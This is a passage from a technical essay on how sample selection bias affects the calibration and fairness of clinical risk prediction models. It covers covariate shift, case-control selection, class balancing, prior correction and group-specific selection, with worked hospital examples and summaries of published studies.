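*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves a stronger result for a large class of parametric models. When such a model is well specified, no method that learns from the same labelled source data can beat unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. The excess loss in the target is proportional to Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, where n is the number of selected cases. I_S, the Fisher information in the source, measures how precisely the source data determine the parameters, and I_T is the same quantity for the target. For the model with two age bands, the trace is 0.5/0.9 + 0.5/0.1 = 5.6, compared with 2 for a random sample of the district. The hospital therefore needs about 2.8 times as many records as it would without selection, even if it uses no weights.

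If the model estimates a separate risk for each age band, weighting changes nothing, because each estimate is the observed rate in that band. Weighting makes estimates less precise when a correct model shares information between bands. If both bands had the same risk and the model had one parameter for it, the unweighted estimate would make full use of all 1,000 records, while the weighted estimate would be about as precise as an unweighted estimate from 360 records.

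Ge and colleagues show that when the model is misspecified, unweighted maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong answer where the weighted version converges to the best available one. They argue that modern models are flexible enough to be approximately well specified, but they also cite a proof that unweighted fitting can be suboptimal for kernel methods, which are very flexible. A developer with a large model and plenty of data has less reason to use weights, but a flexible model can still fit poorly where the source data are sparse.

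### Regions with no selected cases

If the clinic turned away everyone aged 75 or older, positivity would fail for them. The straight line would pass through 0.10 in both younger bands and predict 0.10 for the oldest patients too, whose true risk is 0.50. It would be perfectly calibrated at the clinic, but in the district its scores would be too low by 0.32 for villagers and 0.08 for townspeople. Another model could predict 0.90 for the oldest and fit the clinic's data equally well.

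Weighting can't help here, because the weight for an older patient would be 0.45/0 and the sample has no older patients to weight. Du and Wu therefore assume positivity, meaning that the chance of selection is never zero. Ulichney and Coston require that chance to stay above some positive minimum, and they also limit how much more common any kind of case can be in the target than in the source. Positivity can be partly tested from the data, unlike the assumption that selection is unrelated to the outcome given X. The hospital could learn from a list of residents' ages that it had seen none of the 1,000 older patients.

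Ulichney and Coston also simulated violations of these assumptions to test how well four methods estimated a model's loss in the target. When a tail region of the source gradually lost its labels, three methods remained unbiased. When an unobserved variable affected both the outcome and the availability of labels, all four became increasingly biased. The first result presumably depends on being able to predict the loss in the tail from the loss elsewhere, which wouldn't be possible for the clinic's older patients.

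### Balancing the populations or declining to predict

Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Sample selection bias in machine learning for healthcare*, argue that balancing the selected and target populations can reduce predictive performance. They propose predicting only for patients who resemble the selected ones and referring the rest to clinicians. Their T-Net has two neural networks. One learns from all patients to predict who is selected, and the other learns from the selected patients to predict the outcome. A new patient gets a risk score only if the first network classifies them as selected. A variant, MT-Net, performs both tasks in one network with shared layers.

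The experiments used simulated patients, 70,692 diabetes records from a US telephone survey, and 20,352 Mexican COVID-19 records. The researchers created the selection by leaving out 5 to 40 per cent of patients, and measured AUROC. They compared their method with an uncorrected model and with several corrections. KMM and KLIEP weight the selected patients to match the target, imputation fills in the missing outcomes, and DANN learns a representation of patients that hides whether they were selected.

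| Result | Simulated | COVID-19 | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in AUROC for the uncorrected model | Over 7% | 2% | 3% |
| Corrections that did worse than the uncorrected model | KLIEP, imputation | KMM, imputation | DANN, imputation |
| Gap between selected and unselected patients: DANN | 43% | 5% | 33% |
| Gap between selected and unselected patients: KLIEP | 56% | 8% | 15% |
| Gap between selected and unselected patients: KMM | 51% | 7% | 16% |

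Chauhan and colleagues measured the drop against a benchmark called Oracle, which tests the model only on patients from the selected population. T-Net stayed within 0.002 of Oracle on the COVID-19 data and within 0.005 on the diabetes data at every combination of outcome and selection rates. Of the methods compared with Oracle, MT-Naive, a version of MT-Net that scores every patient, differed most, by up to 0.227 on COVID-19 and 0.135 on diabetes. The next largest differences were 0.166 for DANN on COVID-19 and 0.080 for KLIEP on diabetes.

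This comparison favours T-Net because it tests T-Net only on the patients for whom T-Net makes a prediction, but tests the other methods on everyone. T-Net uses the same risk network as the uncorrected model, so its entire advantage over that model comes from leaving patients out of the test. At the X-ray clinic, making no predictions for patients aged 75 or older would improve the district's Brier score from 0.17 to 0.09 without changing any of the remaining predictions. It would also leave 80 per cent of villagers and 500 of the 600 patients with pneumonia without a prediction, although the model's prediction of 0.5 was correct for older patients.

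Chauhan and colleagues assume that selection depends only on features, but their formula for simulating selection also uses the outcome. On one side of a random boundary it selects only patients with the outcome, and on the other side only patients without it. Some combinations of features and outcome therefore have no records, and weighting cannot restore them. The largest gaps in the table are therefore weak evidence about selection on covariates. The COVID-19 and diabetes experiments are more relevant because selection in them did depend only on features, and there the uncorrected model lost just 2 to 3 per cent on average. None of the experiments measured calibration.

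Their argument about balancing is still partly right. A method like DANN can discard useful information, because hiding whether a patient reached the X-ray clinic would mean hiding age, and the model would again predict 0.14 for everyone. Weighting a model that already fits well can also add noise for no benefit, as the results of Ge and colleagues imply. But weights are still useful when the model is too simple or can't use a variable that drives selection. Chauhan and colleagues do not list plain inverse probability weighting among the methods that did worse than no correction.

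Declining to predict makes most sense where there are no selected cases, because no correction works there. Chauhan and colleagues intend their method for settings where the unselected patients are a small subpopulation. They acknowledge that it could worsen inequality if those patients belong to marginalised groups, but argue that referring them to a clinician would not make their care worse.

### Multicalibration across changing populations

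Importance weighting prepares a model for one target population. Multicalibration aims to prepare it for many at once, including ones the developer has never seen. It requires the model's errors to average out to nearly zero under every weighting function h in a chosen collection:

|E[h(X, R) × (R − Y)]| < α

Here α is a small tolerance. If h is 1 for one group at one score and 0 otherwise, the condition checks the calibration of that score within that group. If h is the ratio of target to source frequencies, the condition checks the model's average error in the target using only source data. The score of 0.14 passes an ordinary calibration test at the clinic, but with the weights 0.56 and 5 its average error is 0.9 × 0.56 × (0.14 − 0.10) + 0.1 × 5 × (0.14 − 0.50) = −0.16, which is its error in the district.

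According to *HappyMap* (2023), Kim and colleagues showed that a multicalibrated model can estimate averages in an unseen target about as well as the best weighting function in its collection. If the collection contains the true ratio, the estimate is guaranteed to be good. *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) extends this to collections that contain only an approximation of the true ratio, with a bound on the target error that grows with the distance between the two. Calibration within groups carries over to the target only if the source test also covers the products of the possible shifts with the group and score indicators.

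Ye and Li tested a multicalibration procedure that repeatedly finds the worst remaining calibration violation and adjusts the predictions to reduce it. In their simulations with continuous outcomes, a random forest often predicted more accurately overall than a linear model but had larger errors within demographic groups. The adjustments reduced these errors when the procedure could use the variables that defined the groups. When neither the groups nor those variables were available, the improvement was negligible, even with flexible decision trees. Multicalibration therefore doesn't correct for an omitted variable that drives selection. Requiring calibration in more groups and score ranges also slightly increased the overall prediction error in some settings.

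The guarantee is weakest for groups that are rare in the source. For a target that consists of a single group, Ye and Li's bound is the tolerance α divided by the group's share of the source. At the clinic, where patients aged 75 or older make up a tenth of the records, a tolerance of 0.01 would allow an average error of up to 0.10 in that group. The group's observed pneumonia rate, based on 100 people, has a standard error of 0.05.

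## Selection on the outcome

Adding features to a model doesn't help when selection depends directly on the outcome. Suppose 100,000 residents of the district have had a cough for weeks, and 1,000 of them (1 per cent) have tuberculosis. A random sample of 2,000 of these residents would contain about 20 people with the disease, too few to learn much from. The hospital instead runs a case-control study, enrolling all 1,000 people with tuberculosis (the cases) and a random 1,000 of the 99,000 without it (the controls).

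Everyone with tuberculosis enters the study, and anyone else has a 1/99 chance of entering, so the selection ratio is 99 at every value of the features. A Bayes-optimal model fitted to the study data therefore predicts odds that are 99 times too high. For a true risk of 1 per cent, the odds rise from 1/99 to 1, which gives a predicted risk of 50 per cent. For a true risk of 2 per cent, they rise from 2/98 to 2.02, which gives a predicted risk of about 67 per cent.

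| True risk | Risk the model learns |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 2% | 67% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 99% |

Dividing the learned odds by 99 recovers the true ones. If q is the learned probability and k is the selection ratio, the true probability is

p = q / (q + k(1 − q))

For q = 0.50 this gives 0.50/(0.50 + 99 × 0.50) = 0.01.

Selection adds log 99, or about 4.6, to the log-odds of every prediction. The ranking of patients stays the same, so checking only the AUROC would not reveal the error, although every predicted probability strictly between 0 and 1 is wrong.

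The same shift can produce different errors in different groups. If most townspeople have a true risk of 0.1 per cent and most villagers 1 per cent, the typical score is 9 percentage points too high in the town and 49 points too high in the villages. A group-aware Bayes-optimal model still satisfies sufficiency in the district, so dividing its odds by 99 calibrates it in both groups. For a group-blind model, the division restores calibration only for the groups combined.

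### Why logistic regression keeps its slopes

Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds are a weighted sum of the features:

log-odds = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Adding log 99 to both sides gives an equation of the same form, with the same slopes and an intercept of a + 4.6. A logistic regression on case-control data therefore estimates the slopes that hold in the whole district, and only its intercept is wrong.

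Krautenbacher, Theis and Fuchs (2017) note in *Correcting Classifiers for Sample Selection Bias in Two-Phase Case-Control Studies* that this result holds only asymptotically, and only if the model has the correct functional form and features. Suppose the district has three age bands of equal size with tuberculosis risks of 0.1, 0.1 and 2.8 per cent. The hospital numbers the bands 0, 1 and 2 and gives age a single slope, which fits poorly, as the straight line did at the X-ray clinic. Fitted to the whole district, the regression multiplies the odds by 11.0 for each step up in age. Fitted to the case-control data, it multiplies them by 9.5, because nearly two-thirds of the people in the study come from the oldest band. Weighting each control by 99 would restore the slope, but subtracting 4.6 from the intercept would leave it unchanged.

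### When an odds ratio survives selection

Raising e to the power of a slope gives an odds ratio, the odds of the outcome for people with some exposure divided by the odds for people without it, with the other features equal. If smokers in the district have a 2 per cent risk of tuberculosis and non-smokers 1 per cent, the odds ratio is (2/98)/(1/99) = 2.02. In the case-control study both odds are 99 times higher, so the ratio is still 2.02.

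Didelez and colleagues state exactly when this works. Let E be the exposure and C the other covariates in the analysis. The odds ratio between E and Y given C is the same in the selected data as in the population if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- S ⊥ Y | (E, C). Among people with the same exposure and covariates, selection has nothing to do with the outcome, so the selection ratio is 1.
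- S ⊥ E | (Y, C). Among people with the same outcome and covariates, selection has nothing to do with the exposure.

The second condition covers case-control studies, and it also allows selection to depend on C, provided that the analysis includes C. This matters for matched studies, in which researchers choose controls who resemble the cases in characteristics such as age. Suppose smoking and age are unrelated in the district, but each raises the risk of tuberculosis. They will then be related among people with tuberculosis, because a young person with the disease is more likely than an older one to be a smoker. Matching makes selection depend on age, so selection also becomes related to smoking, and the odds ratio for smoking is correct only if the analysis includes age.

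Didelez and colleagues illustrate this with a study of hormone replacement therapy and transient cerebral ischaemia, a brief loss of blood supply to the brain. The researchers had matched controls to cases by age. The odds ratios, relative to people who had never used the therapy, were 1.90 for former users, 2.07 for users of oestrogen and 1.29 for users of a combined treatment. These estimates apply to the population if the assumed graph is right, but the study cannot provide an odds ratio for age, because the matching fixed the association between age and the disease in the sample.

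An odds ratio alone does not give anyone's risk. A ratio of 1.90 could mean that the risk is 0.19 per cent in exposed people and 0.10 per cent in unexposed people, or 17 per cent and 10 per cent. The ratio is therefore enough for researchers who want to know whether an exposure is associated with a disease, but not for a doctor who wants a patient's probability of disease.

### Class balancing

Machine-learning developers often deliberately turn an ordinary sample into something like a case-control study. If 1 per cent of patients have a disease, a classifier that labels everyone healthy is right 99 per cent of the time, and developers worry that a model trained on such data will learn to do this. They therefore balance the classes, usually to equal numbers. Random undersampling discards patients without the disease, and random oversampling duplicates patients with it. *SMOTE* (Chawla, Bowyer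 and colleagues, 2002) introduced a method of the same name that creates artificial cases at points between an existing case and one of its nearest neighbours among the cases. That paper had 34,416 citations by November 2026, according to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026).

Undersampling is selection on the outcome in the strict sense. Oversampling and SMOTE change the class proportions in the same way, but SMOTE also alters the distribution of features among the cases, so the odds identity holds only approximately for SMOTE. If a fraction π of the original patients have the outcome, balancing the classes to equal numbers gives a selection ratio of (1 − π)/π.

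Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, measured the effect of balancing the training data on logistic regression, with and without a ridge penalty, which shrinks the slopes. They simulated 24 scenarios, with 2,500 or 5,000 patients in the training data, between 3 and 24 predictors, and an outcome in 30, 10 or 1 per cent of patients. Each scenario had 2,000 runs and an unbalanced test set of 100,000 patients. The models trained on the original data had a median AUROC at least as high as those trained on balanced data in every scenario. Undersampling often reduced the median AUROC, which is unsurprising when 2,500 patients include only 25 cases and the method keeps 25 of the others.

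The balanced models greatly overestimated risk. The calibration intercept is the amount added to every predicted log-odds to make the predictions right on average, so it is 0 for a calibrated model and negative for one that overestimates risk. Without balancing, the median intercepts were between −0.05 and 0.03. With balancing, they were −0.7 or lower when 30 per cent of patients had the outcome, −2.1 or lower at 10 per cent and −4.5 or lower at 1 per cent. The odds identity gives −0.85, −2.2 and −4.6 for these three rates.

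One clinical example used data from 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour in or near an ovary, of whom 20 per cent had a malignant tumour. Every model had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.80. The calibration intercept was 0.06 for the standard regression without balancing, and between −1.32 and −1.50 for the models trained on balanced data. The original training data contained 518 malignant and 2,177 benign tumours, so balancing the classes is predicted to shift the intercept by −log(2,177/518), or −1.44.

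### The case for balancing and the threshold reply

At a threshold of 0.5, the unbalanced standard regression found only 31 per cent of the malignant tumours but cleared 96 per cent of the benign ones. After balancing, the models found 69 to 75 per cent of the malignant tumours and cleared 74 to 78 per cent of the benign ones. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues got results in the same ranges from the unbalanced models by lowering the threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data.

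A balanced score exceeds 0.5 when its odds exceed 1. By the odds identity, this happens when the true odds exceed π/(1 − π), where π is the prevalence, or equivalently when the true risk exceeds π. Balancing and then using a threshold of 0.5 is therefore the same as using the prevalence as the threshold for the true risk.

Developers who balance the classes by default may not notice that they are choosing how many unnecessary treatments to accept for each necessary one. Treating everyone with a risk above 1 per cent means accepting up to 99. This may be sensible for a cheap second test but not for surgery. With calibrated probabilities, a doctor can set a different threshold for each. In the ovarian example, choosing whom to treat by applying thresholds of 0.3 or higher to the balanced scores did more harm than treating no one, by a measure that weighs unnecessary treatments against necessary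 ones.

The threshold reply holds only if balancing doesn't improve the ranking, and for some learning methods it apparently does. In their original paper, Chawla and colleagues compared SMOTE combined with undersampling to a decision tree whose bias towards the rare class they varied directly. On one data set, SMOTE with undersampling gave a better trade-off between the two kinds of error at every point. Intharah and colleagues describe a 2019 benchmark by Kovács, covering 104 data sets, in which SMOTE raised the average AUROC from 0.812 to 0.881 for decision trees and from 0.857 to 0.900 for support vector machines. The odds identity doesn't rule out such gains, since it describes Bayes-optimal models, and a weak method may fail to learn the pattern of a rare class at all.

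The gains from balancing mostly disappear with stronger methods. In *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022) compared classifiers by F1, a score that combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that are correct. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, balancing helped every classifier. When they tuned the threshold, balancing helped only the two weak ones. The strongest classifiers, XGBoost and CatBoost, did best with a tuned threshold and no balancing. In a benchmark by Intharah and colleagues, SMOTE made no significant difference to the AUROC of random forests or gradient boosting, which both combine many decision trees. With TabPFN-3.5, a model pretrained on synthetic tables, SMOTE lowered the AUROC by a median of 0.017 and worsened the Brier score.

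Balancing is therefore worth trying with a weak method when only the ranking matters. If the model must supply probabilities, a stronger method trained on the original data is a better starting point.

### Calibration in other kinds of model

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues studied only logistic regression, whose form fits the odds identity exactly. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues extended the simulations to six algorithms in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (2024). In all 18 scenarios, models trained without balancing were calibrated at least as well as balanced ones. Balancing did improve how well support vector machines and random forests ranked patients by risk when only 2 per cent had the outcome. Random forests with oversampling were often well calibrated in the simulations, but not when predicting deaths among intensive-care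 patients from real records.

*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested balancing methods on ten clinical data sets with 605,842 patients. Balancing typically lowered the AUROC by 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the method, and raised the Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080. In one case, undersampling for a random forest that predicted low blood sugar from over 3.6 million measurements improved the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91 but worsened the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118.

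Their calibration intercepts make it possible to check the odds identity on real data. The predicted shift in this table is −log((1 − π)/π).

| Task and model | Prevalence | Predicted shift | No balancing | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
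| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

Undersampling comes close to the prediction in all three rows. Oversampling and SMOTE also come close for logistic regression but can fall far short for tree-based models. This is probably because a flexible model can fit duplicated or synthetic cases in small, separate regions, so the inflated risks affect few new patients. This benefit is unreliable, as the diabetes row shows. The intercept also measures only the average error.

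This pattern helps to reconcile Andersen and colleagues' findings with those of a study more favourable to SMOTE. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested two tree ensembles on five data sets and found that SMOTE worsened calibration only slightly and usually improved discrimination enough to justify the loss. Undersampling did damage that grew steeply with the imbalance. The two studies agree about undersampling, but Andersen and colleagues found no general gain in discrimination from SMOTE to offset the loss of calibration.

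Many developers would not notice this problem, because they don't measure calibration. Intharah and colleagues found no calibration measure in any of 71 empirical studies of SMOTE and related methods, and only two of 110 applied papers they examined in full assessed calibration. In the medical literature, they found 14 studies that compared calibration with and without oversampling. Nine found it worse with oversampling, four found no harm and one had mixed results. Under TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, authors who balance classes should now explain why and how, and report any recalibration.

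### Prior correction

If the hospital knows how common tuberculosis is in the district, it can repair the case-control model without collecting more data. Let τ be the prevalence in the target population and s the share of cases in the sample. The selection ratio is then

k = (s/(1 − s)) × ((1 − τ)/τ)

For the case-control study, k is 1 × 99 = 99. Subtracting log k from the intercept of the logistic regression, or dividing the odds from any other model by k, corrects the predicted risks. Statisticians call this prior correction. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) is a standard reference for it in political science.

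The correction depends on an accurate value of τ. If the hospital uses a wrong prevalence, τ′, the corrected odds equal the true odds multiplied by (τ′/(1 − τ′))/(τ/(1 − τ)). In the district, where τ is 1 per cent, a guess of 2 per cent about doubles everyone's corrected odds, and a guess of 0.5 per cent about halves them.

| True risk | Learned from the study | Corrected with 0.5% | Corrected with 1% | Corrected with 2% |
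|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 92% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 99% | 33% | 50% | 67% |

Correcting with a prevalence that is wrong by a factor of two leaves far smaller errors than not correcting at all, and the ranking stays the same. But the errors could still change decisions. If doctors treat anyone with a risk above 15 per cent, the patient whose true risk is 10 per cent gets treatment only under the highest guess of the prevalence. The software package Zelig, which implements King and Zeng's method, accepts a lower and an upper bound for τ when the user doesn't know the exact value. With bounds of 0.5 and 2 per cent, the hospital could tell this patient only that the risk lies between 5 and 18 per cent. Unlabelled records from the target population can sometimes narrow the range.

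Prior correction also assumes that the selection ratio is the same for everyone and that the model has accurately learned the probabilities in the selected data. In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance*, Piccininni and colleagues (2024) tested an equivalent formula on logistic and tree-based models, using simulations and data from a stroke trial. Models trained on balanced data were very poorly calibrated without the correction and generally better calibrated with it.

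Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, found that the formula can fail for random forests. They predicted wildfires in part of Alberta, Canada, where 0.06 per cent of their training records contained a fire. They kept all the fires and between 1 and 10 per cent of the other records, trained the forests and applied the formula to correct for the sampling. The predicted number of fires should not have depended on the sampling rate or on how many predictors each tree considered at a split, but the largest prediction was over 40 per cent higher than the smallest.

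This is partly because the formula magnifies small errors in predictions near 1. In a simulation with a selection ratio of about 33, two forests with different settings had almost the same average prediction before correction. Their highest predictions were 0.984 and 0.952, which the formula reduced to 0.649 and 0.373. A forest that is slightly overconfident on the balanced data can therefore give badly wrong predictions for the target population.

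Phelps and colleagues recommend learning the correction from data instead, with a method that can adjust the shape of the calibration curve as well as its level. Estimating only a new intercept may not be enough. In simulations by Carriero and colleagues, this made the predictions right on average but left scores too extreme or too moderate. A developer who balanced the data can recalibrate on the original records. The hospital with the case-control study has no such records, so it would need to test a random sample of residents for tuberculosis. At 1 per cent prevalence, a sample of 2,000 would again contain only about 20 cases.

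## Selection on the outcome together with group or covariates

Prior correction divides everyone's odds by the same number, so it fails when the selection ratio differs between groups. Suppose the hospital phones residents a month after they saw a doctor about a cough and asks whether they had pneumonia. Among people who didn't have pneumonia, 80 per cent answer in both the town and the villages. People who had it answer less often because some are still ill, with half answering in the town and a quarter in the villages.

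These selection chances are those in S_YA, a selection mechanism from Pfohl and colleagues. Here the town is group 0, with a selection ratio of 0.625 (0.5/0.8), and the villages are group 1, with a ratio of 0.3125 (0.25/0.8). The table covers 1,000 townspeople and 1,000 villagers with the same features and the same true risk of 50 per cent.

| | Town | Villages | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had pneumonia | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
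| Had pneumonia and answered | 250 | 125 | 375 |
| Did not have pneumonia | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Did not have pneumonia and answered | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Pneumonia rate among those who answered | 38% | 24% | 32% |

The answers show a difference between the two places that does not exist. A group-aware model learns this difference and predicts 0.38 for townspeople and 0.24 for villagers. Phoning more residents or testing the model on held-out respondents would not reveal the error.

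The ranking is also wrong across places. Within each place, patients keep their order, because selection multiplies all their odds by the same number. But a townsperson with a true risk of 40 per cent scores 0.29, while a villager with a true risk of 50 per cent scores only 0.24. If the hospital offered X-rays to the patients with the highest scores first, the townsperson would get one before the villager.

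### Leaving the group out of the model

A group-blind model returns 0.32 for all 2,000 people, which is 0.18 too low, but the false difference is gone. Removing the group works here because the two places have the same true risk and the features don't show where a patient lives. If the features included a postcode, the model would return 0.38 and 0.24 again.

When the groups' true risks differ, removing group membership from the model's inputs can make predictions more accurate for one group and less accurate for the other. In the simulation by Pfohl and colleagues, cases with a feature value of −1 have a true risk of 0.40 in group 0 and 0.73 in group 1. Under S_YA, a group-aware Bayes-optimal model predicts 0.30 for group 0 and 0.46 for group 1. A group-blind one predicts 0.36 for both, which is closer to the true risk for group 0 and further from it for group 1.

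These errors come from losing cases with the outcome at different rates, which is a different problem from having few records of a group. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) tested the second problem by removing increasing shares of a disadvantaged group from the training data, up to the whole group, regardless of outcome. The gap in equal opportunity, which is the difference between groups in the share of positive cases that a model finds, stayed roughly constant in all the data sets. In two of them it shrank slightly when the whole group was missing. This fits the odds identity, since selection on the group alone has a ratio of 1. But it also suggests that the features predicted the outcome in much the same way in both groups, and equal opportunity does not measure calibration.

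### Correcting each group separately

The hospital can repair the group-aware model by dividing its predicted odds by 0.625 in the town and by 0.3125 in the villages. It needs the prevalence of pneumonia in each place to find these numbers. *Correcting Underrepresentation and Intersectional Bias for Classification* (2023) studies a similar problem, in which the biased data retain a group-specific fraction of positive cases, and shows that a group's positive rates in biased and unbiased data determine that fraction.

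The overall prevalence is not enough to correct the scores in both places. If the hospital knew only that half of all 2,000 people had pneumonia, prior correction would give a single ratio of 375/800 = 0.47. Dividing the odds by this ratio would raise the scores from 0.38 and 0.24 to 0.57 and 0.40. The average error would be much smaller, but the odds in the town would still be twice those in the villages.

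Some researchers have tried to repair decisions without knowing the ratios. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) considers training data that keep each positive case from a disadvantaged group B only with probability β. If the features determine the outcome, enough data still lead to the right classifier. Otherwise, a small β can make negatives outnumber positives in a region where most members of group B are truly positive, and an ordinary classifier then labels the whole region negative. If 80 per cent of them are positive, this happens once β falls below a quarter.

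*A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) examines a theoretical remedy for this kind of bias. Under certain conditions, a classifier trained on the biased data can match the best classifier for unbiased data if its developers force it to satisfy equalized odds, meaning that true positive and false positive rates are the same in every group. But the paper notes that the match covers only the yes-or-no predictions. The predicted probabilities may still be wrong, so this remedy wouldn't help a doctor who needs to know a patient's risk.

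### When sufficiency survives selection

Pfohl and colleagues work out when a model that satisfies sufficiency in the selected data also satisfies it in the target population. They start from Bayes' rule, which relates the frequency of an outcome in one group to its frequency among the group's selected cases:

P(Y | R, A) = P(Y | S = 1, R, A) × P(S = 1 | R, A) / P(S = 1 | Y, R, A)

The same equation holds for all groups together, without A. Dividing the first equation by the second gives

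P(Y | R, A) / P(Y | R) = F₁ × F₂ × F₃

where

- F₁ = P(Y | S = 1, R, A) / P(Y | S = 1, R). This is 1 if the model satisfies sufficiency in the selected data.
- F₂ = P(S = 1 | R, A) / P(S = 1 | R). This is 1 if, at a given score, the group has the same chance of selection as everyone else.
- F₃ = P(S = 1 | Y, R) / P(S = 1 | Y, R, A). This is 1 if the group also has the same chance of selection as everyone else with that score and outcome.

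The left side is 1 for every group and outcome exactly when sufficiency holds in the target population. Suppose that in the phone survey, the group-aware model gives 600 townspeople and 600 villagers a score of 0.24 each.

| | Town | Villages |
|---|---|---|
| Had pneumonia | 200 of 600 (33%) | 300 of 600 (50%) |
| Answered, having had pneumonia | 100 | 75 |
| Answered, not having had it | 320 | 240 |
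| Pneumonia rate among those who answered | 24% | 24% |

For villagers with pneumonia, F₁ is 1, because the rate among respondents is the same in both places. F₂ is 0.525/0.6125 = 0.86, because a slightly smaller share of villagers answered. F₃ is 0.35/0.25 = 1.4, because 35 per cent of all patients with pneumonia answered but only 25 per cent of the villagers with it did. The product is 1.2, so pneumonia is 20 per cent more common among these villagers than among all 1,200 people with the same score. Sufficiency therefore fails in the district, even though it holds among respondents.

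If selection depends on Y alone, F₃ is 1, because people with the same outcome have the same chance of selection wherever they live. F₁ is 1 for a group-aware Bayes-optimal model. The remaining factor, F₂, does not depend on Y, so it multiplies the probabilities of having and not having pneumonia by the same number. These two probabilities must add up to 1 both before and after the multiplication, so that number must be 1. Sufficiency therefore holds, but the model is miscalibrated because every group's odds are wrong by the same constant factor.

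When selection depends on Y and A, F₃ usually departs from 1 by different amounts for people with and without the outcome, so F₂ cannot offset both. An exception is the case of the clerk who loses a third of all village files regardless of diagnosis. This loss changes F₃ equally for both outcomes and F₂ cancels it, so sufficiency still holds even though S depends on both Y and A.

For selection on X or A alone, Pfohl and colleagues regroup F₂ and F₃ into two other ratios that compare cases with the same score but different outcomes, the first across the whole population and the second within each group. Both ratios are 1 if selection is unrelated to the outcome at a given score. They analyse separation with similar identities that swap the roles of R and Y.

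### Which properties each mechanism assures

Pfohl and colleagues apply this reasoning to seven selection mechanisms and mark each property with a tick or a cross. A tick means that a Bayes-optimal model fitted to the selected data is certain to have the property in the target population. A cross means that the causal graph does not guarantee the property, though it may still hold in particular numerical cases. This table lists the properties with ticks. "Calibration" means subgroup calibration, and "other differences" covers outcome shift, presentation shift and the complex shifts that combine two kinds of difference.

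| Arrows into S | Group-aware, any group difference | Group-blind, covariate shift | Group-blind, label shift | Group-blind, other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Sufficiency, calibration | Sufficiency, calibration | Separation | None assured |
| A | Sufficiency, calibration | Sufficiency, calibration | None assured | None assured |
| X and A | Sufficiency, calibration | Sufficiency, calibration | None assured | None assured |
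| Y | Sufficiency | Sufficiency | Separation | None assured |
| X and Y | None assured | None assured | Separation | None assured |
| A and Y | None assured | None assured | None assured | None assured |
| X, A and Y | None assured | None assured | None assured | None assured |

Whether a group-aware model keeps both properties depends only on the selection mechanism. The model keeps both if selection does not depend on the outcome, keeps sufficiency if selection depends on the outcome alone, and is guaranteed neither if selection depends on the outcome and anything else. For a group-blind model, how the groups differ also matters. Many of the failures in the last column are not due to selection, because a group-blind model lacks these guarantees even in complete data.

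The crosses for group-blind models under covariate shift mark properties that are not guaranteed but can still hold. Suppose town and villages have the same risk at each age, age is the only feature, and selection follows S_YA. If the learned risk rises steadily with age, each score corresponds to a single age, so patients with the same score have the same true risk in both places and sufficiency holds. Sufficiency can fail if two ages share a score. Suppose all patients of one age live in the town and have a true risk of 33 per cent, all patients of another age live in the villages and have a true risk of 50 per cent, and the model gives both ages a score of 0.24, as in the previous example. The same score then corresponds to different true risks in the two places.

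Four of the crosses for separation in the label-shift column seem stricter than necessary. Pfohl and colleagues do not treat separation as guaranteed when selection depends on A, but they note that, without selection, any group-blind model satisfies separation under label shift, however badly it fits. Selection in the training data affects which score the model learns but not the distribution of X in the target population, so a group-blind model should satisfy separation there under all seven mechanisms.

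### The selection simulation

Pfohl and colleagues checked part of the table with simulated data. The two groups are the same size and differ in both the distribution of X and the chance of Y at each X.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of X | Normal, mean −2, variance 1 | Normal, mean 0, variance 1 |
| True log-odds of Y | 0.5X + 0.1 | −X |
| S_X: chance of selection | 1 − (4/25)X² | 1 − (4/25)X² |
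| S_Y: chance if Y = 1, if Y = 0 | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.4 |
| S_YA: chance if Y = 1, if Y = 0 | 0.5, 0.8 | 0.25, 0.8 |

For each mechanism, the researchers drew 50,000 selected cases for training and 20,000 cases from the full population for testing. They fitted gradient-boosted trees to X alone, to X and A, and to each group separately. They chose tree size by five-fold cross-validation. They then sorted the test scores into ten bins of equal size and plotted the outcome frequency in each bin, by group, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

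They report that the calibration curves matched the properties in their table. The odds identity gives the curves that a group-aware Bayes-optimal model should produce:

| Score | S_X, both groups | S_Y, both groups | S_YA, group 0 | S_YA, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Under S_Y, both groups share a curve below the diagonal, so the scores are too high but sufficiency holds. Under S_YA, the scores are too low and each group has its own curve. With about 1,000 test cases per group in a typical bin, the confidence intervals extend about 0.03 on either side, so the gaps between the groups are far too large to be due to chance.

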